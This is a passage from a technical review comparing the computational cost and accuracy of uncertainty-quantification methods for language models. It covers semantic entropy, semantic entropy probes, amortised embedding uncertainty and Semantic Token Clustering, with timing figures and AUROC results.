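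$$f\left(1-\frac1s\right),$$

which can never exceed *f*. In this example, generating nine answers instead of ten would save about twice as much, assuming the model generates them one after another.

Measured times are close to this example. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, March 2026) timed 15 uncertainty methods on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from three sets of factual questions, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The methods that compare answers used five sampled answers plus the model's main answer.

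Semantic entropy added between 187% and 480% to the time needed for the main answer alone. The study also timed predictive entropy, which uses the same sampled answers and their token probabilities but does not compare meanings. The difference between the two methods is therefore roughly the time spent on entailment clustering. It accounts for 2.4% to 7.7% of the time that semantic entropy adds, about 5% on average, and this is the most that a faster comparison could save.

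Comparison could take a larger share of the time with ten answers. Suppose five answers take 95 units of time to generate and 5 to compare. Ten answers would take 190 units to generate. If all ten differed, the number of judgements would rise from 20 to 90, and comparison would take 22.5 units, or 11% of the total. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes entailment clustering as needing far less computation than generation, even though its version compares every pair.

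EigenScore compares hidden states and needs no entailment model, but it took longer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset than Deg, which applies an entailment model to the text of the answers alone. The difference was at most 8%, and extracting the hidden states may explain it.

Deg was also 3% to 24% faster than semantic entropy in every combination, probably because it does not use token probabilities, which take time to compute. In 15 of the 18 combinations, the time saved was more than the estimated time for entailment clustering. Discrete semantic entropy does not need token probabilities either, so switching to it might save more time than switching to embeddings.

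The comparison matters even less when responses are longer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took an average of 12.79 seconds to generate one response on a single GPU. Generating ten such responses one after another would take more than two minutes, and half a second of entailment clustering would add 0.4% to that time. The paper's own method, which makes small changes to the embeddings inside the model, needs only one response and added 0.28 or 0.90 seconds, depending on the version.

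Getting more information from each answer can reduce the computation needed for generation. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho (2025) lower the probability of tokens that would make a new answer resemble an earlier one, then reweight the answers to correct for the resulting bias. With 16 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA.

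But this method requires more computation per answer. The model has to generate the answers one after another, and the entailment model compares every candidate token's continuation with all earlier answers. With ten answers of five tokens each and ten candidates per token, that takes 4,500 entailment judgements. The method is therefore worthwhile only if it greatly reduces the number of answers needed, which a comparison at a fixed 16 answers cannot show.

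### Amortised Semantic Embedding Uncertainty

Larger savings come from methods that need only one answer. Grewal and colleagues developed an amortised version of Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, which moves most of the work into training. They fine-tune the language model on TriviaQA together with a small network that reads the model's internal representation of a text *x*. This network outputs a normal distribution *q* over a vector *z*, which is meant to represent the meaning of the whole text. A second small network tries to reconstruct the text's sentence embedding *e* from *z*. Training minimises

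$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big]-\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(e\mid z)\big].$$

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises distributions far from a standard normal. The second term rewards vectors from which the network can reconstruct the embedding.

When the model later answers a question, the method draws several vectors from *q* after each token and computes their average cosine similarity. It takes the median of these averages over all tokens, subtracts it from 1 and adjusts the result for length. Drawing vectors takes far less computation than generating answers, and the method no longer needs the sentence encoder.

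Grewal and colleagues tested this version on two datasets they had not used for fine-tuning, NQ Open and Flan QA. For all three models, it had a higher AUROC than length-normalised predictive entropy computed from a single answer. It was generally less accurate than the version that uses several answers, though the two were comparable for Mistral-7B.

As evidence that the learned vectors carry meaning, Grewal and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 1.00 between "What is the capital of England?" and "What is the biggest city in the UK?". The answer to both is London, but a model could be sure of one and unsure of the other. The method also requires access to the model's weights and separate fine-tuning for each model.

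### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, leave the language model unchanged and train a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict from a hidden state whether the model's semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they save a hidden state from one answer and sample ten more answers to compute discrete semantic entropy. They choose the threshold between high and low that makes the entropies within each group as uniform as possible.

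Training the probe requires questions but no correctness labels. It takes ten sampled answers per training question, and the probe later saves ten per question scored, so the savings offset the training samples after about as many questions as it was trained on. Using the probe takes little more than one dot product. It can also be applied to the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has generated anything, where it predicts semantic entropy only slightly less accurately.

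In one test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B each TriviaQA question with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's training data included no questions with passages, but its predicted probability of high entropy fell too.

Kossen and colleagues also compared these probes with probes trained directly on correctness labels. On datasets seen in training, the two kinds detected wrong answers about equally well. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and answer length. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten answers. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because semantic entropy misses them too.

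### Semantic Token Clustering

Cao and colleagues developed Semantic Token Clustering alongside their timing study. The method needs neither fine-tuning nor sampled answers for training. Instead of grouping whole answers, it uses the model's own token embeddings to sort the vocabulary into 16,000 groups before use, so that "TV" and "television" end up together. It leaves numerals ungrouped because different numbers can have similar embeddings. The sorting runs once per model and takes between 48 seconds and 34 minutes.

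As the model answers, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same group as the chosen one. It also includes tokens that match the beginning of the remaining text, such as "tele" when the answer continues with "television". If $\hat p_i$ is this total at step *i*, the uncertainty score is

$$1-\prod_i\hat p_i.$$

For example, if the model gives "television" a probability of 0.5, "TV" 0.3 and "tele" 0.1, the total is 0.9. A one-token answer then has a score of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

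The method increased the time for the main answer by 0.5% to 7.3% and ran without a GPU. The table shows the method's AUROC averaged over the six models, using correctness labels from GPT-4.1.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the answer, without grouping | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, five sampled answers | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

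Much of this accuracy comes from the answer's own probability, which beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA and WebQuestions even without grouping. The comparison may understate how well semantic entropy works, because five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 leave little room for disagreement. The prompts also asked for very short answers. With longer answers, the score could reflect length more than uncertainty, because it is not normalised for length.

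Cao and colleagues also timed Claim Conditioned Probability, which needs only one answer but uses an entailment model to compare alternative tokens. It added 62% to 221% to the time for the main answer, at a similar AUROC. Semantic Token Clustering, which replaces the entailment model, reduced this added time by 98% on average. The reduction is this large because there is no repeated generation to take up most of the time.
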